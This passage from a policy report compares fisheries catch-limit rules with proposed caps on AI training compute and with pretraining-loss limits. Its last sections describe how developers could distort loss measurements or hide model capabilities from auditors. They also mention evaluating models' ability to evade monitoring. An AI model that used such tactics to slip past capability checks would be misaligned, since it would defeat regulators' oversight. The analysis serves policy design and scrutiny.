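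None of this changed what boats could catch, because the rebuilding plan set the catch limit at 2,200 tonnes in both years. The fleet had landed 1,199 tonnes in 2024-25. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Coastal Pelagic Species Management Team Report on Pacific Sardine Harvest Specifications* (2026) calls the risk of exceeding the OFL "extremely low". That is true if the OFL is close to the estimate of 4,645 tonnes, but a sigma of 2.0 implies a 35% chance that the true OFL is below 2,200 tonnes. Either the catch limit is riskier than the report suggests, or a sigma of 2.0 overstates the uncertainty.

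### Margins for whales and other marine mammals

Managers of marine mammals used percentiles before the US councils did. As Ralston and colleagues describe, the International Whaling Commission's procedure for baleen whales calculates a probability distribution for the catch limit and sets the limit near the 40th percentile. The US rule for marine mammals uses the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate to calculate the number of deaths at which managers must act.

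In the P* formula, the 40th percentile gives a multiplier of 0.88 at a sigma of 0.5 and 0.78 at a sigma of 1. The 20th percentile gives 0.66 and 0.43. The percentile alone doesn't show how cautious a rule is, because the whaling rule applies its percentile to the final catch limit, while the US rule applies its percentile only to the estimated number of animals. US managers then multiply that estimate by half the population's maximum growth rate and by a recovery factor that can be as low as 0.1.

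### What a buffer achieves and what it costs

Mildenberger and colleagues simulated a buffer equivalent to a P* of 0.25. It reduced the catch by about 8% and the risk of a depleted stock by a quarter to a half. That is a worthwhile tradeoff, but the Pacific Council's usual P* of 0.40 to 0.45 gives much less protection.

The actual frequency of overfishing can also differ from P*. The thesis *The effects of life history strategy and uncertainty on a probability-based approach* simulated fishing on three species at three levels of uncertainty. For the species whose numbers of young vary greatly from year to year, the frequency of overfishing exceeded P* and rose over time. For slow-breeding species with steadier numbers, the risk was more predictable, but they may be less able to recover once fishing has depleted them.

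### Equal probabilities and unequal harm

The thesis also criticises P* for measuring only how likely overfishing is and not how severe it would be. Under the same assumptions as before, there is a one-in-twenty chance that the limit exceeds the true OFL by a factor of at least

exp((z + 1.645) × sigma).

At a P* of 0.40, this factor is 2 for a stock with a sigma of 0.5, 4 for a sigma of 1, and 16 for a sigma of 2. The council accepts the same probability of overfishing for all three stocks, but a bad error could destroy the stock with a sigma of 2 and might only set back the one with a sigma of 0.5.

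A council could instead limit the chance of a large error. Suppose it will accept a one-in-twenty chance of a limit more than twice the true OFL. The multiplier is then 2 × exp(−1.645 × sigma):

| Sigma | Multiplier at P* = 0.40 | Factor with a one-in-twenty chance | Multiplier that keeps that factor at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 4 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 16 | 0.07 |

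For the best-assessed stocks, the two approaches give the same limit. For stocks with the poorest data, the second would cut the limit by 93%, compared with 40% under the first. Few fisheries could withstand the larger cut, which may be one reason why councils prefer to state the risk as a simple probability of overfishing.

Some councils take harm into account by varying P*. The Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council (2015) requires more confidence of avoiding overfishing for stocks that are small, or whose biology makes them vulnerable in ways the assessment leaves out. The Gulf Council's *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems* describes a South Atlantic scoring system that sets P* partly from a stock's condition, productivity and exposure to fishing. These adjustments answer much of the objection, but someone still has to decide how far to lower P* for a vulnerable stock.

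### When sigma is a guess

Sigma is uncertain even for the best-assessed stocks, and for the others it is mostly judgement. Errors in sigma matter more when P* is low. If the true sigma is twice the one managers used, an intended P* of 0.40 gives an actual probability of 0.45 that the limit is too high. An intended P* of 0.05 gives 0.21, about four times the risk managers meant to accept. Low values of P* also produced more variable risks in the thesis's simulations. A low P* depends on the tail of the distribution, which nobody has enough data to describe well.

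Managers still have good reason to choose a low P*. The real risk of 21% is higher than they intended, but it is less than half of the 45% they would face with the higher P*.

The formula also assumes that the estimate is right on average. Edgar and colleagues found an average revision of 11.5% for biomass. If an OFL estimate were too high by that much, the 9% cut at a sigma of 0.36 and a P* of 0.40 would not fully offset the bias, and the limit would be too high slightly more than half the time. Managers should therefore correct for any known bias before applying the buffer.

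A fixed percentage cut doesn't require an estimate of sigma. The Pacific Council's groundfish plan also allows flat cuts of 25% for the middle category and 50% for the poorest, and the Mid-Atlantic's fallback is to fish at 75% of Fmsy. A flat cut is easier to administer, but nobody can tell from the percentage alone how much risk the council has accepted, because that depends on sigma. A 25% cut corresponds to a P* of 0.28 if sigma is 0.5 and 0.39 if sigma is 1.

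### A buffer for a training cap

For a training cap, the best estimate is L/A, where A is the efficiency multiplier, so the buffered cap is

C = (L / A) × exp(z × sigma).

This example uses the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP as the limit on effective compute, L. It assumes that after one year the best estimate of A is 6, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and that sigma is 1.2, the working value from the spread of published estimates. The table also shows the chance that a model trained at the cap would exceed 3 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute, roughly the level of DeepSeek-V3.

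| P* | Multiplier | Cap (FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (no buffer) | 1 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 18% |
| 0.40 | 0.74 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.14 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 0.5% |

A P* of 0.40, which is normal in a fishery, leaves a one-in-twenty chance that the cap allows at least 5.3 times the intended effective compute. A P* of 0.05 makes such an error very unlikely, but if A really is 6, it limits models to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP of effective compute, about a seventh of what the regulator had considered acceptable.

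The uncertainty in sigma matters much more at the lower P*. With sigma between 0.71 and 1.8, the range used in the earlier calculations, the cap at a P* of 0.40 would be between 1.1 × 10^23 and 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. At a P* of 0.05, it would be between 8.6 × 10^21 and 5.2 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixfold range. A regulator who chooses a low P* should therefore publish the caps for several values of sigma and explain the choice among them.

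An estimate of A also goes out of date much faster than a fish stock assessment. Without a new measurement, sigma reaches 2.4 after two years. With A at 36, the cap at a P* of 0.05 would then be about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, far below the 10^22 FLOP at which monitoring begins under the draft. Without the buffer, the cap would be 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Most of the reduction in that second year would come from uncertainty about A, and new measurements could reverse much of it.

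As with Pacific cod, this gives the industry a reason to help, because companies that disclose verified training records would reduce sigma and raise the cap for everyone. If verified records cut sigma from 1.2 to 0.5 and the estimate of A stayed the same, the cap at a P* of 0.05 would triple to 7.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The regulator would have to set sigma from the quality of the records, because companies could otherwise lower it by agreeing on a convenient method.

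### Choosing P*

Better data can improve sigma, but they can't determine P*. A simple model shows what the choice involves. Measure errors in the limit on the log scale. Suppose each unit by which the limit is too high does harm h, and each unit by which it is too low costs b in lost benefits. Raising the limit slightly adds expected harm of h multiplied by the chance that it is already too high, and saves b multiplied by the chance that it is too low. The two balance when

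P* = b / (b + h).

A P* of 0.45 is therefore right if a limit that is too high does 1.2 times as much damage as one that is too low by the same factor. The ratio is 1.5 for a P* of 0.40, 4 for 0.20 and 19 for 0.05. These ratios are only a rough guide, because real harm rarely grows in proportion to the error and a fishery can pass a point from which the stock doesn't recover. A council can still use them to check whether its P* matches what its members believe.

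For a training cap, b is the value of the AI systems that a needlessly low limit would delay or prevent, and h is the expected damage from systems more capable than the limit was meant to allow. A regulator who copied a P* of 0.40 from fisheries would be assuming that setting the limit too low and setting it too high are almost equally bad. Few supporters of a cap believe that, and anyone who did would have little reason to want a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP.

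Elected governments, or a body that answers to them, should choose P* before they see the next estimate. The law could also set a maximum P*, as the Pacific Council's plan does. A maximum would matter more for a training cap than for a fishery, because a small increase in P* raises the limit more when P* is low. Raising P* from 0.40 to 0.45 at a sigma of 0.5 increases a catch limit by 7%, while raising it from 0.05 to 0.10 at a sigma of 1.2 would increase the training cap by 55%.

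## Limiting how much the limit may change in a year

A buffer that lowers the catch limit by a fixed percentage doesn't make the limit more stable. If a new estimate is 30% lower than the last one, the limit still falls by 30%. Many fisheries bodies therefore add a stability constraint, which restricts how much the limit may rise or fall from one period to the next.

Fleets and processors ask for limits on yearly quota changes because they make commitments that last longer than a year. A skipper has to repay the loan on a boat, and a processing plant needs staff and buyers before the fish arrive. The European Commission (2024) lists better industry planning as a benefit of its multiannual plans. Businesses may also fail before a stock recovers. SeafoodSource's *Norway, EU, UK agree to cut quotas in North Sea* reports that after ICES advised closing the North Sea cod fishery for 2026, the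 Shetland Fishermen's Association called the move "fleet-ending madness". The governments agreed on a 44% cut instead.

### When part of the change is noise

Stability also has a statistical justification. Suppose a stock stays the same size, but each year's estimate has an independent error with a sigma of 0.2. If managers follow every estimate fully, the limit has the same sigma. If they move the limit only a fraction w of the way towards each new figure, on a log scale, its sigma settles at

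sigma × √(w / (2 − w)).

With w at one half, that is 0.115, because the limit now averages the errors of several years.

The same caution does harm when the stock is really shrinking. If biomass falls by 20% a year, a limit that moves only halfway to its new target each year ends up 25% too high and stays there. Averaging also helps less when errors persist from one assessment to the next, as they often do.

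Iceland uses a simple version of this method for cod. The limit is the average of the previous year's limit and 20% of the reference biomass, according to *Cod Gadus morhua* (2026), the advice from the country's marine research institute, MFRI.

ICCAT (2022), the international commission for Atlantic tunas, adopted a procedure for Atlantic bluefin tuna that smooths changes in the catch limit in two ways. It averages abundance indices over three years, then takes the square root of the ratio between the formula's new limit and the old one, so a 44% increase becomes 20%. The procedure also forbids rises above 20% and cuts above 35%. Because of the square root, these constraints take effect only when the formula calls for a rise of more than 44% or a cut of more than 58%.

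### Constraints in use

| Fishery | Largest rise | Largest cut | Period | When the constraint stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic bluefin tuna | 20% | 35% (10% in the first period) | 3 years | Exceptional circumstances |
| Southern bluefin tuna | 3,000 tonnes | 3,000 tonnes | 3 years | Exceptional circumstances |
| Northeast Arctic cod | 20% | 20% | 1 year | Spawning stock below 460,000 tonnes |
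| ICES rule for stocks without a full assessment | 20% | 30% | 2 years | Biomass index below its trigger |

Both tuna procedures also keep the limit the same when the change would be very small. The threshold is 100 tonnes for southern bluefin, and 50 or 1,000 tonnes for Atlantic bluefin, depending on the area.

Allowing larger cuts than rises makes sense if overfishing does more harm than a missed catch, but mistaken cuts then take a long time to reverse. After a 35% cut, Atlantic bluefin managers would need three successive 20% rises to regain the old limit, which would take nine years. Even equal percentages don't cancel, since a 20% cut followed by a 20% rise leaves the limit 4% lower. A 2021 proposal for North Atlantic albacore in ICCAT's papers would have allowed cuts of 20% and rises of 25%, which cancel exactly.

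*cat3advice* (Fischer, 2025), a guide to software for the ICES rule, gives an example for plaice in the western English Channel. The formula gave a 35% cut, to 1,134 tonnes, and the constraint raised the advice to 1,219 tonnes.

The EU's North Sea plan, *Regulation (EU) 2018/973 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), allows ministers to set a higher limit for the sake of stability. They may use the upper part of a stock's range of fishing pressures to keep yearly changes in the limit within 20%, but only while the stock is above its trigger. Below the trigger, they must take measures to rebuild the stock quickly.

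A constraint on increases can also limit the damage from a misleading index. The southern bluefin tuna commission's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (CCSBT, 2025) reports that the formula produced an increase of 7,633 tonnes (37%) for 2027 to 2029. The constraint reduced the recommended increase to 3,000 tonnes, giving a catch limit of 23,647 tonnes. Almost all of the increase came from the catch rates of Japanese longline boats, while the two genetic data series barely affected the result. The scientists had concerns about the catch-rate index but agreed to use the procedure.

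### Simulations with wrong assessments

In the Gulf of Maine cod simulations by Mazur and colleagues, the constrained ramp gave higher catches than the ramp or the P* rule in the first five years if the assessment was correct. In the long term, it gave the lowest and least stable catches of the four rules. They were lowest because the rule couldn't take full advantage of unusually large groups of young fish, and least stable probably because they were still rising towards a level that the other rules had already reached.

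When the assessment assumed the wrong natural mortality, the constrained ramp gave the highest and most stable long-term catches. Under this rule, the catch could never exceed the estimated overfishing limit (OFL), even if staying below it required a cut of more than 20%.

In *Testing strategies for incorporating new information in fisheries management*, a study presented at an Australian conference, Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2025) tested four rules on simulated fish with two life histories. They gave the assessment model wrong values for natural mortality, steepness, past catches or the sizes of fish that the gear catches, so that the overfishing limit (OFL) came out 25% too high or too low. In some simulations the error lasted, and in others analysts corrected it after the first assessment.

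Of the four rules, one used the existing probability-based buffer and another phased in changes to the catch. A third limited changes in the acceptable biological catch (ABC) to 15%, and the fourth put the same limit on changes in fishing pressure. For stocks that started at 48% of their unfished size, all four gave stable catches. For stocks that started at 28% or 34%, the existing rule took several years to stabilise catches. The limit on the ABC was the most cautious because it raised catches gradually. The limit on fishing pressure gave the greatest stability but increased the risk to depleted stocks.

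These results support constraints when the stock is healthy and the error is moderate. But an error of 25% is not extreme, since with the Pacific Council's default sigma of 0.5, an OFL would be off by more than that about 60% of the time.

### When the stock falls faster than the limit

A constraint can cause overfishing even if every estimate is correct. Suppose a stock starts at 100,000 tonnes with a target harvest rate of 20%. Several years of poor breeding then shrink it by 15% a year, not counting catches. The next table compares a catch limit that follows the stock with one that can fall by at most 20% a year.

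| Years elapsed | Biomass, no constraint | Limit, no constraint | Biomass, constrained | Limit, constrained | Share taken, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 65,000 | 13,000 | 65,000 | 16,000 | 25% |
| 2 | 42,250 | 8,450 | 39,250 | 12,800 | 33% |
| 3 | 27,463 | 5,493 | 20,563 | 10,240 | 50% |

The harvest rate rises every year even though managers keep cutting the limit. The extra catch shrinks the stock further, so after three years it is a quarter smaller than it would be without the constraint on annual changes.

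Switching the constraint off below 50,000 tonnes would prevent most of this damage. The limit would fall to 7,850 tonnes in the second year, and the stock would be only 7% smaller after the third. But the fleet would face a 51% cut in one year, which the constraint was meant to prevent.

Something similar happened to Northeast Arctic cod, which Norway and Russia manage together. Their limit for 2021 was 885,600 tonnes, based on a forecast that the spawning stock would be 1.37 million tonnes that year. Scientists now estimate it was about 790,000. For 2022, ICES's *Cod (Gadus morhua) in subareas 1 and 2 (Northeast Arctic)* reports that the formula gave 530,020 tonnes, a 40% cut. The constraint limited the cut to 20%, so the advised catch was 708,480 tonnes, although ICES expected this to produce a fishing pressure of 0.62, against a target of 0.40. For 2023, the constraint raised the formula's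 477,505 tonnes to 566,784. The limit was cut by another 20% in 2024.

The Russian-Norwegian group JRN-AFWG has assessed Northeast Arctic cod since ICES suspended Russian participation in 2022. Its *Advice on fishing opportunities for Northeast Arctic cod in 2025* estimates that fishing pressure, measured as an instantaneous rate, rose from 0.43 in 2019 to 0.59 in 2023. If fishing were the only cause of death, a rate of 0.40 would remove 33% of the fish in a year and a rate of 0.59 would remove 45%. The group states that the constraint had kept fishing pressure "well above the target" for several years.

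Few young fish had joined the stock, and assessments had overestimated its size, so the constraint was not the only cause. For 2023, JRN-AFWG had expected a fishing pressure of 0.48 with the constraint in place. The catch was only 3% above the limit, so later revisions to the stock estimate probably explain most of the difference between 0.48 and 0.59. Still, ICES had evaluated this rule in 2016 and 2021 and found it precautionary both times.

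The constraint stopped applying for 2025, when scientists expected a spawning stock of 450,572 tonnes, just below the trigger. The advised catch fell by 31% to 311,587 tonnes. Under the plan, the constraint also stops applying if the forecast for any of the next three years is below the trigger, so more accurate forecasts might have ended it sooner.

The 2025 quota was 340,000 tonnes, 9% above the advice. Howell, Aune and colleagues (2025) warned in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2025* that setting more quotas above the advice could delay recovery. They advised 269,440 tonnes for 2026, about half of what the formula had given for 2022. Kjøllesdal reports in *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod* that the advice for 2027 rises to 312,667 tonnes because a moderately large group of fish born in 2021 is reaching catchable size.

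### A 20% constraint on a training cap

A training cap would normally have to fall quickly. Suppose the efficiency multiplier, A, grows 6-fold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates. To hold effective compute constant, the regulator has to divide the cap by six every year, a cut of 83%. If the law allows cuts of at most 20% a year, permitted effective compute grows by a factor of 4.8 (6 × 0.8) each year. After three years, it is about 110 times the original limit (4.8^3).

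The same calculation for other published rates gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly cut needed | Effective compute after three years, 20% cuts | Effective compute after three years, fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 52% | 4.7 times | 9.3 times |
| 3-fold | 67% | 14 times | 27 times |
| 6-fold | 83% | 110 times | 216 times |
| 16-fold | 94% | 2,100 times | 4,100 times |

Three annual cuts of 20% lower the cap by about half, which does little to offset any of these rates. Limiting cuts to 20% a year would hold effective compute steady only if efficiency grew no faster than 1.25-fold a year. Iceland's method would also fail, because averaging last year's cap with the formula's new one can never cut the cap by more than half in a year. At 6-fold annual progress, effective compute would reach more than 33 times the limit after three years.

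### Stability around a falling schedule

A regulator can still make the cap predictable by measuring changes from a falling schedule instead of from last year's cap. The law could set a cut of 36% every quarter, which matches 6-fold progress a year, and limit only departures from that schedule. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would fall to 1.7 × 10^23 after one year. If the Atlantic bluefin percentages applied, a new estimate of A could move that figure down to 1.1 × 10^23 or up to 2 × 10^23.

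With an extra cut of up to 35% each year, the regulator could hold effective compute constant as long as A grew no more than 9.2-fold a year. If A grew 16-fold a year, effective compute would rise to about five times the limit in three years, far less than the 2,100 times in the table. But with the working sigma of 1.2 around a best estimate of 6, there is a 36% chance that the true gain exceeds 9.2-fold. A restriction on extra cuts would therefore too often prevent the regulator from cutting enough to hold effective compute constant.

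Restricting only increases is safer, and it does little harm with a training cap. Suppose a regulator overestimates A by a factor of two, sets the cap at half the correct level and then discovers the mistake. If the law forbids any increase, the cap stays too low until the correct cap falls to the same level. That takes less than five months if progress is 6-fold a year and about eight months if it is 3-fold. A fishery under the same restriction could lose catch for much longer because the correct catch limit has no steady downward trend.

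The regulator could then set each quarter's cap at the scheduled figure or the formula's result, whichever is lower. Developers would know the highest possible cap years in advance, but they would still need notice of an extra cut. If progress is 6-fold a year, effective compute can rise by 16% during each month of notice, so a month's notice is acceptable but a year's is too long.

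## Setting a limit when there is no assessment

The rules described so far need an estimate of biomass, but most fish stocks don't have one. In 2022, ICES lacked a full assessment for more than 60% of the 250 or more stocks it advises on. Worldwide, conventional assessments cover only about 12% of marine fisheries, according to an estimate cited in *Data-Limited Stock Status Assessment of Bonga Shad* (Atem, Kindong and colleagues, 2026). Surveys and age samples often cost more than a small fishery can justify, yet managers may still have to limit the catch. They then use whatever data they have, usually past catches, the trend in a survey, or the lengths of landed fish.

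### Limits from past catch alone

The simplest rules use only the landings record. The Gulf Council has two such rules, and its scientific advisers choose between them by judging whether recent landings are safe. If they think the landings are safe, the overfishing limit (OFL) is the average of recent landings plus two standard deviations, and the default acceptable biological catch (ABC) is the average plus one standard deviation. If they think the landings may be unsustainable, the OFL is the average and the default ABC is 75% of the OFL.

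Suppose landings averaged 10,000 tonnes over ten years, with a standard deviation of 1,500. The first version gives an ABC of 11,500 tonnes and the second gives 7,500. The experts' judgement can therefore raise the limit by about half, even though the rule exists because they have little evidence on which to base that judgement.

The council puts the risk of exceeding the OFL under the first version at 16%. That figure is the chance that landings vary by more than one standard deviation above the ABC. It would be the risk of overfishing only if the true OFL were the average plus two standard deviations, which the landings record cannot confirm. The formula also gives a higher ABC when landings are more erratic. If the standard deviation were 3,000 tonnes instead of 1,500, the ABC would rise to 13,000 tonnes, whereas the buffers described earlier get larger as uncertainty grows.

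The main weakness of all such rules is that past catch reveals little about how many fish are left. The invented stock from the start of this report produces a surplus of 15,000 tonnes a year at a biomass of 150,000 tonnes, and the same surplus at 50,000. A fleet that lands 15,000 tonnes every year could be fishing either stock, and its records would look identical:

| | Large stock | Small stock |
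|---|---|---|
| Biomass (tonnes) | 150,000 | 50,000 |
| Yearly landings | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Share of the stock taken | 10% | 30% |
| True OFL at a 20% harvest rate | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Limit at 75% of average landings | 11,250 | 11,250 |

The limit of 11,250 tonnes is less than half of what the large stock could support, and slightly more than the OFL of the small one. The small stock would still grow, because its surplus exceeds the new limit. But if earlier overfishing had reduced it to 30,000 tonnes, the surplus would be only 10,200 tonnes, and this seemingly cautious limit would shrink the stock every year.

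More elaborate catch-only models don't remove this problem. CMSY++, one of the methods that Atem and colleagues used, tries many combinations of growth rate and carrying capacity in an equation like the one for the invented stock. It keeps the combinations that fit the catches and an assumed range for how much of the unfished stock remains. The result depends heavily on that assumption. Even if an analyst knew the invented stock's growth rate and carrying capacity exactly, the OFL would be 10,000 tonnes if they assumed that 25% of the unfished stock remains, and 30,000 tonnes if they assumed 75%.

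Atem and colleagues applied such methods to bonga shad, a herring-like fish that feeds many coastal households in Cameroon and Nigeria. Reported catches rose from 30,883 tonnes in 1990 to 152,805 in 2019. The researchers had no official catches for 2022 and 2023, so they used the average of the previous three years, and their only index of abundance ended in 2008. They found that the stock was in good condition but that the latest catch exceeded the maximum sustainable yield. The warning about the catch is useful, but the finding of good condition depends heavily on prior assumptions, as they acknowledge for the years after 2008.

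### Rules that use a survey or fish lengths

A trend rule multiplies the last catch limit by the recent change in a survey index, so nobody has to convert the index to tonnes. ICES long used the "2 over 3" version, which divides the average of the latest two index values by the average of the three before them. If the index falls by 20% on this measure, so does the advised catch.

A trend rule has no target. If the last limit was too high and the index is flat, the new limit is too high as well, and a depleted stock can stay depleted. ICES used to deal with this by making an extra cut when a stock seemed to be in poor condition, but that cut didn't steer the stock towards any particular level.

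Fish lengths provide some of the missing information. Under heavy fishing, few fish live long enough to grow large, so the average length in the catch falls. Scientists can calculate the average length to expect at a chosen fishing pressure and compare it with the average in the catch. This costs little because it requires only a measuring board and a sample of the catch. But the comparison can mislead when an unusually large group of young fish reaches catchable size, because the average length then falls while the stock is growing, and the rule lowers the catch limit.

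### The ICES rule step by step

The current ICES rule for many stocks with a survey index and length data combines both signals:

new advice = A × r × f × b × m.

A is the previous advised catch, and the other four letters are multipliers. The table shows how each multiplier is calculated for an invented stock whose survey catch rates were 10, 12, 11, 9 and 8 kg per hour in the last five years.

| Part | Calculation | Example |
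|---|---|---|
| A, previous advice | Carried over | 1,000 tonnes |
| r, survey trend | Average of the last two index values / average of the three before | 8.5 / 11 = 0.77 |
| f, fishing pressure | Average length in the catch / reference length | 27 cm / 30 cm = 0.90 |
| b, biomass safeguard | Latest index / trigger, but never above 1 | 8 / 9.1 = 0.88 |
| m, precautionary multiplier | Set by how fast the species grows | 0.95 |
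| New advice | A × r × f × b × m | 581 tonnes |

The reference length is 0.75 × Lc + 0.25 × L∞. Lc is roughly the length at which the gear starts to catch fish in significant numbers, and L∞ is the length that an old fish approaches. With Lc at 20 cm and L∞ at 60 cm, the reference is 30 cm. This is the average length to expect if fishing kills fish as fast as natural causes do, a rate ICES uses as a stand-in for Fmsy. The weights of 0.75 and 0.25 assume a typical ratio between natural mortality and growth, so the reference can be wrong for a species with an unusual ratio.

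The trigger in b is 1.4 times the lowest index value on record, which is 6.5 in the example, so the trigger is 9.1. When the index is below the trigger, the safeguard makes an extra cut and switches off the stability constraint, which normally limits cuts to 30%. If the lowest value had been 5, the trigger would have been 7 and b would have been 1. The formula would then have given 661 tonnes, and the constraint would have raised that to 700.

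A multiplier of 0.95 in effect raises the target average length from 30 cm to 31.6 cm. It doesn't shrink the catch by 5% each time until nothing is left, because lighter fishing lets fish grow longer, which raises f. When the survey is steady and above the trigger, the advice stops changing once f reaches 1/0.95, or about 1.05.

When a stock has no usable length data, ICES drops f from the formula and sets m at 0.5. It sets m this low because f is the only term tied to a target.

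### Which fish the rules protect

ICES chose the multipliers using simulations in which scientists knew the true state of each stock. The results depended strongly on k, a measure of how quickly a fish approaches its full length. At a k of 0.2, a fish closes about 18% of the gap between its current and full length each year. In tests of an early version of the rule on 29 stocks, those with a k above 0.32 had a high probability of collapse. Fish with a high k also tend to be short-lived, and their numbers vary widely. A rule that averages five years of surveys can still be responding to a large generation after most of it has died.

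ICES therefore uses the full formula only for slower-growing stocks. It sets m at 0.95 when k is below 0.2 and at 0.90 when k is between 0.2 and 0.32. When k is between 0.32 and 0.45, it multiplies the latest index by a fixed harvest rate and halves the result, so the advice depends on the current survey instead of the previous catch. Very short-lived fish such as anchovy and sprat have separate rules.

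*Risk equivalence in data-limited and data-rich fisheries management* used simulations to compare the rules, with these changes, to the ICES rule for fully assessed stocks. They led to no higher risk of depletion. The standard versions gave lower catches, but versions tuned to an individual stock gave about as much as the full-assessment rule, which could itself fail if its reference points were poorly chosen. Managers can therefore sometimes set a safe limit without a full assessment, provided that they accept a smaller catch and that the index follows the stock, which the northern cod catch rates did not.

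### Pretraining loss as an indicator

A regulator who can't estimate the efficiency multiplier, A, could likewise tie a limit to something observable. The MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP resembles a catch-only rule, because Scher and colleagues set it slightly below what a leading model had already used. A regulator can't tell from past FLOP totals how capable the next model trained at that level will be. An indicator measured on each new model would be closer to a survey index.

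Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln p.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so each can be calculated from the other, and lower is better for both. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of 41% for the right token, and a loss of 0.69 to 50%.

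OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specified milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the current monitoring of models' written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff said this was not yet a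 specific proposal.

### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure in December and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he names three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

The first is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures, which use Anthropic's version of a general capability index from Epoch AI:

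| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points at almost the same loss, and three versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical losses. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

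The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Kaplan's view that a developer could change its training, at almost no cost, to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will act against human intentions. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, called environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

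Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three more: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would verify the results. He would combine these measures with Amodei's proposal that a company wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for AI research.

Kaplan's company would have to obey any limit, so he has an interest in the outcome. But the first drawback doesn't depend on his motives. Pachocki had listed progress outside pretraining as one of the problems with his own idea, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

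### Does loss track capability?

An index is useful to a fishery if it rises and falls with the stock and if scientists measure it the same way every time. Loss can meet the second condition more easily than the first, but companies split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.20 for both. A regulator could therefore test every model on the same secret text and measure loss per character.

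Loss does worse on the first condition, because capability at a given loss keeps rising. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides the best measurement of this drift, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a fixed loss, their capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, or 52% as fast as the leading open models improved overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The choice of test text made little difference. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a fixed limit on loss would at best halve the pace of progress. Ivanov acknowledges that it might slow progress less, because companies would put more effort into the kinds of training that the limit doesn't cover.

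Fisheries scientists can correct an index for a known drift in catchability, and a regulator could try the same by raising the minimum permitted loss each year. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss about 0.027 lower. At that rate, offsetting a drift of 6.9 points a year would mean raising the minimum by about 0.019 a year. Developers would have to train slightly weaker base models every year, which would undo most of the yearly 0.022 fall in OpenAI's loss before 2026. The calculation is very rough because it takes the ratio of points to loss from two models and the drift from others.

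### Can developers shift it?

A research vessel surveys the stock without the fleet's help, and skippers can't make the fish avoid the survey net. But an AI developer builds the model that the regulator measures. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

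A less obvious version would still defeat a limit. If a developer trained a model to give one token in every thousand a probability of e^−100, the average loss would rise by about 0.1, which is more than four years of OpenAI's progress at the pace before 2026. The model would predict the other 999 tokens as well as before. Keeping the test text secret wouldn't prevent this if the chosen token were common.

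Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, then train the model briefly to bring out any abilities the developer has hidden. They expect auditors to catch flagrant cases but consider some cases unclear, such as when a company adopts a training objective other than predicting the next token. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, as long as nobody deliberately sabotages it, but a binding limit would give companies a reason to sabotage it.

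Loss therefore fails both tests as the only basis for a limit, but it could be useful alongside a second measure, as the survey trend is alongside fish length in the ICES formula. Suppose a regulator prohibited any model with a loss below 0.88 or a capability score above 140. The loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5, and the score limit would have stopped o1 and o3. A company could try to hide capability from the score test too, but it would have to distort two different measurements. Inspectors can also measure loss during pretraining, whereas the finished model's capability score can't be measured until after the later training.

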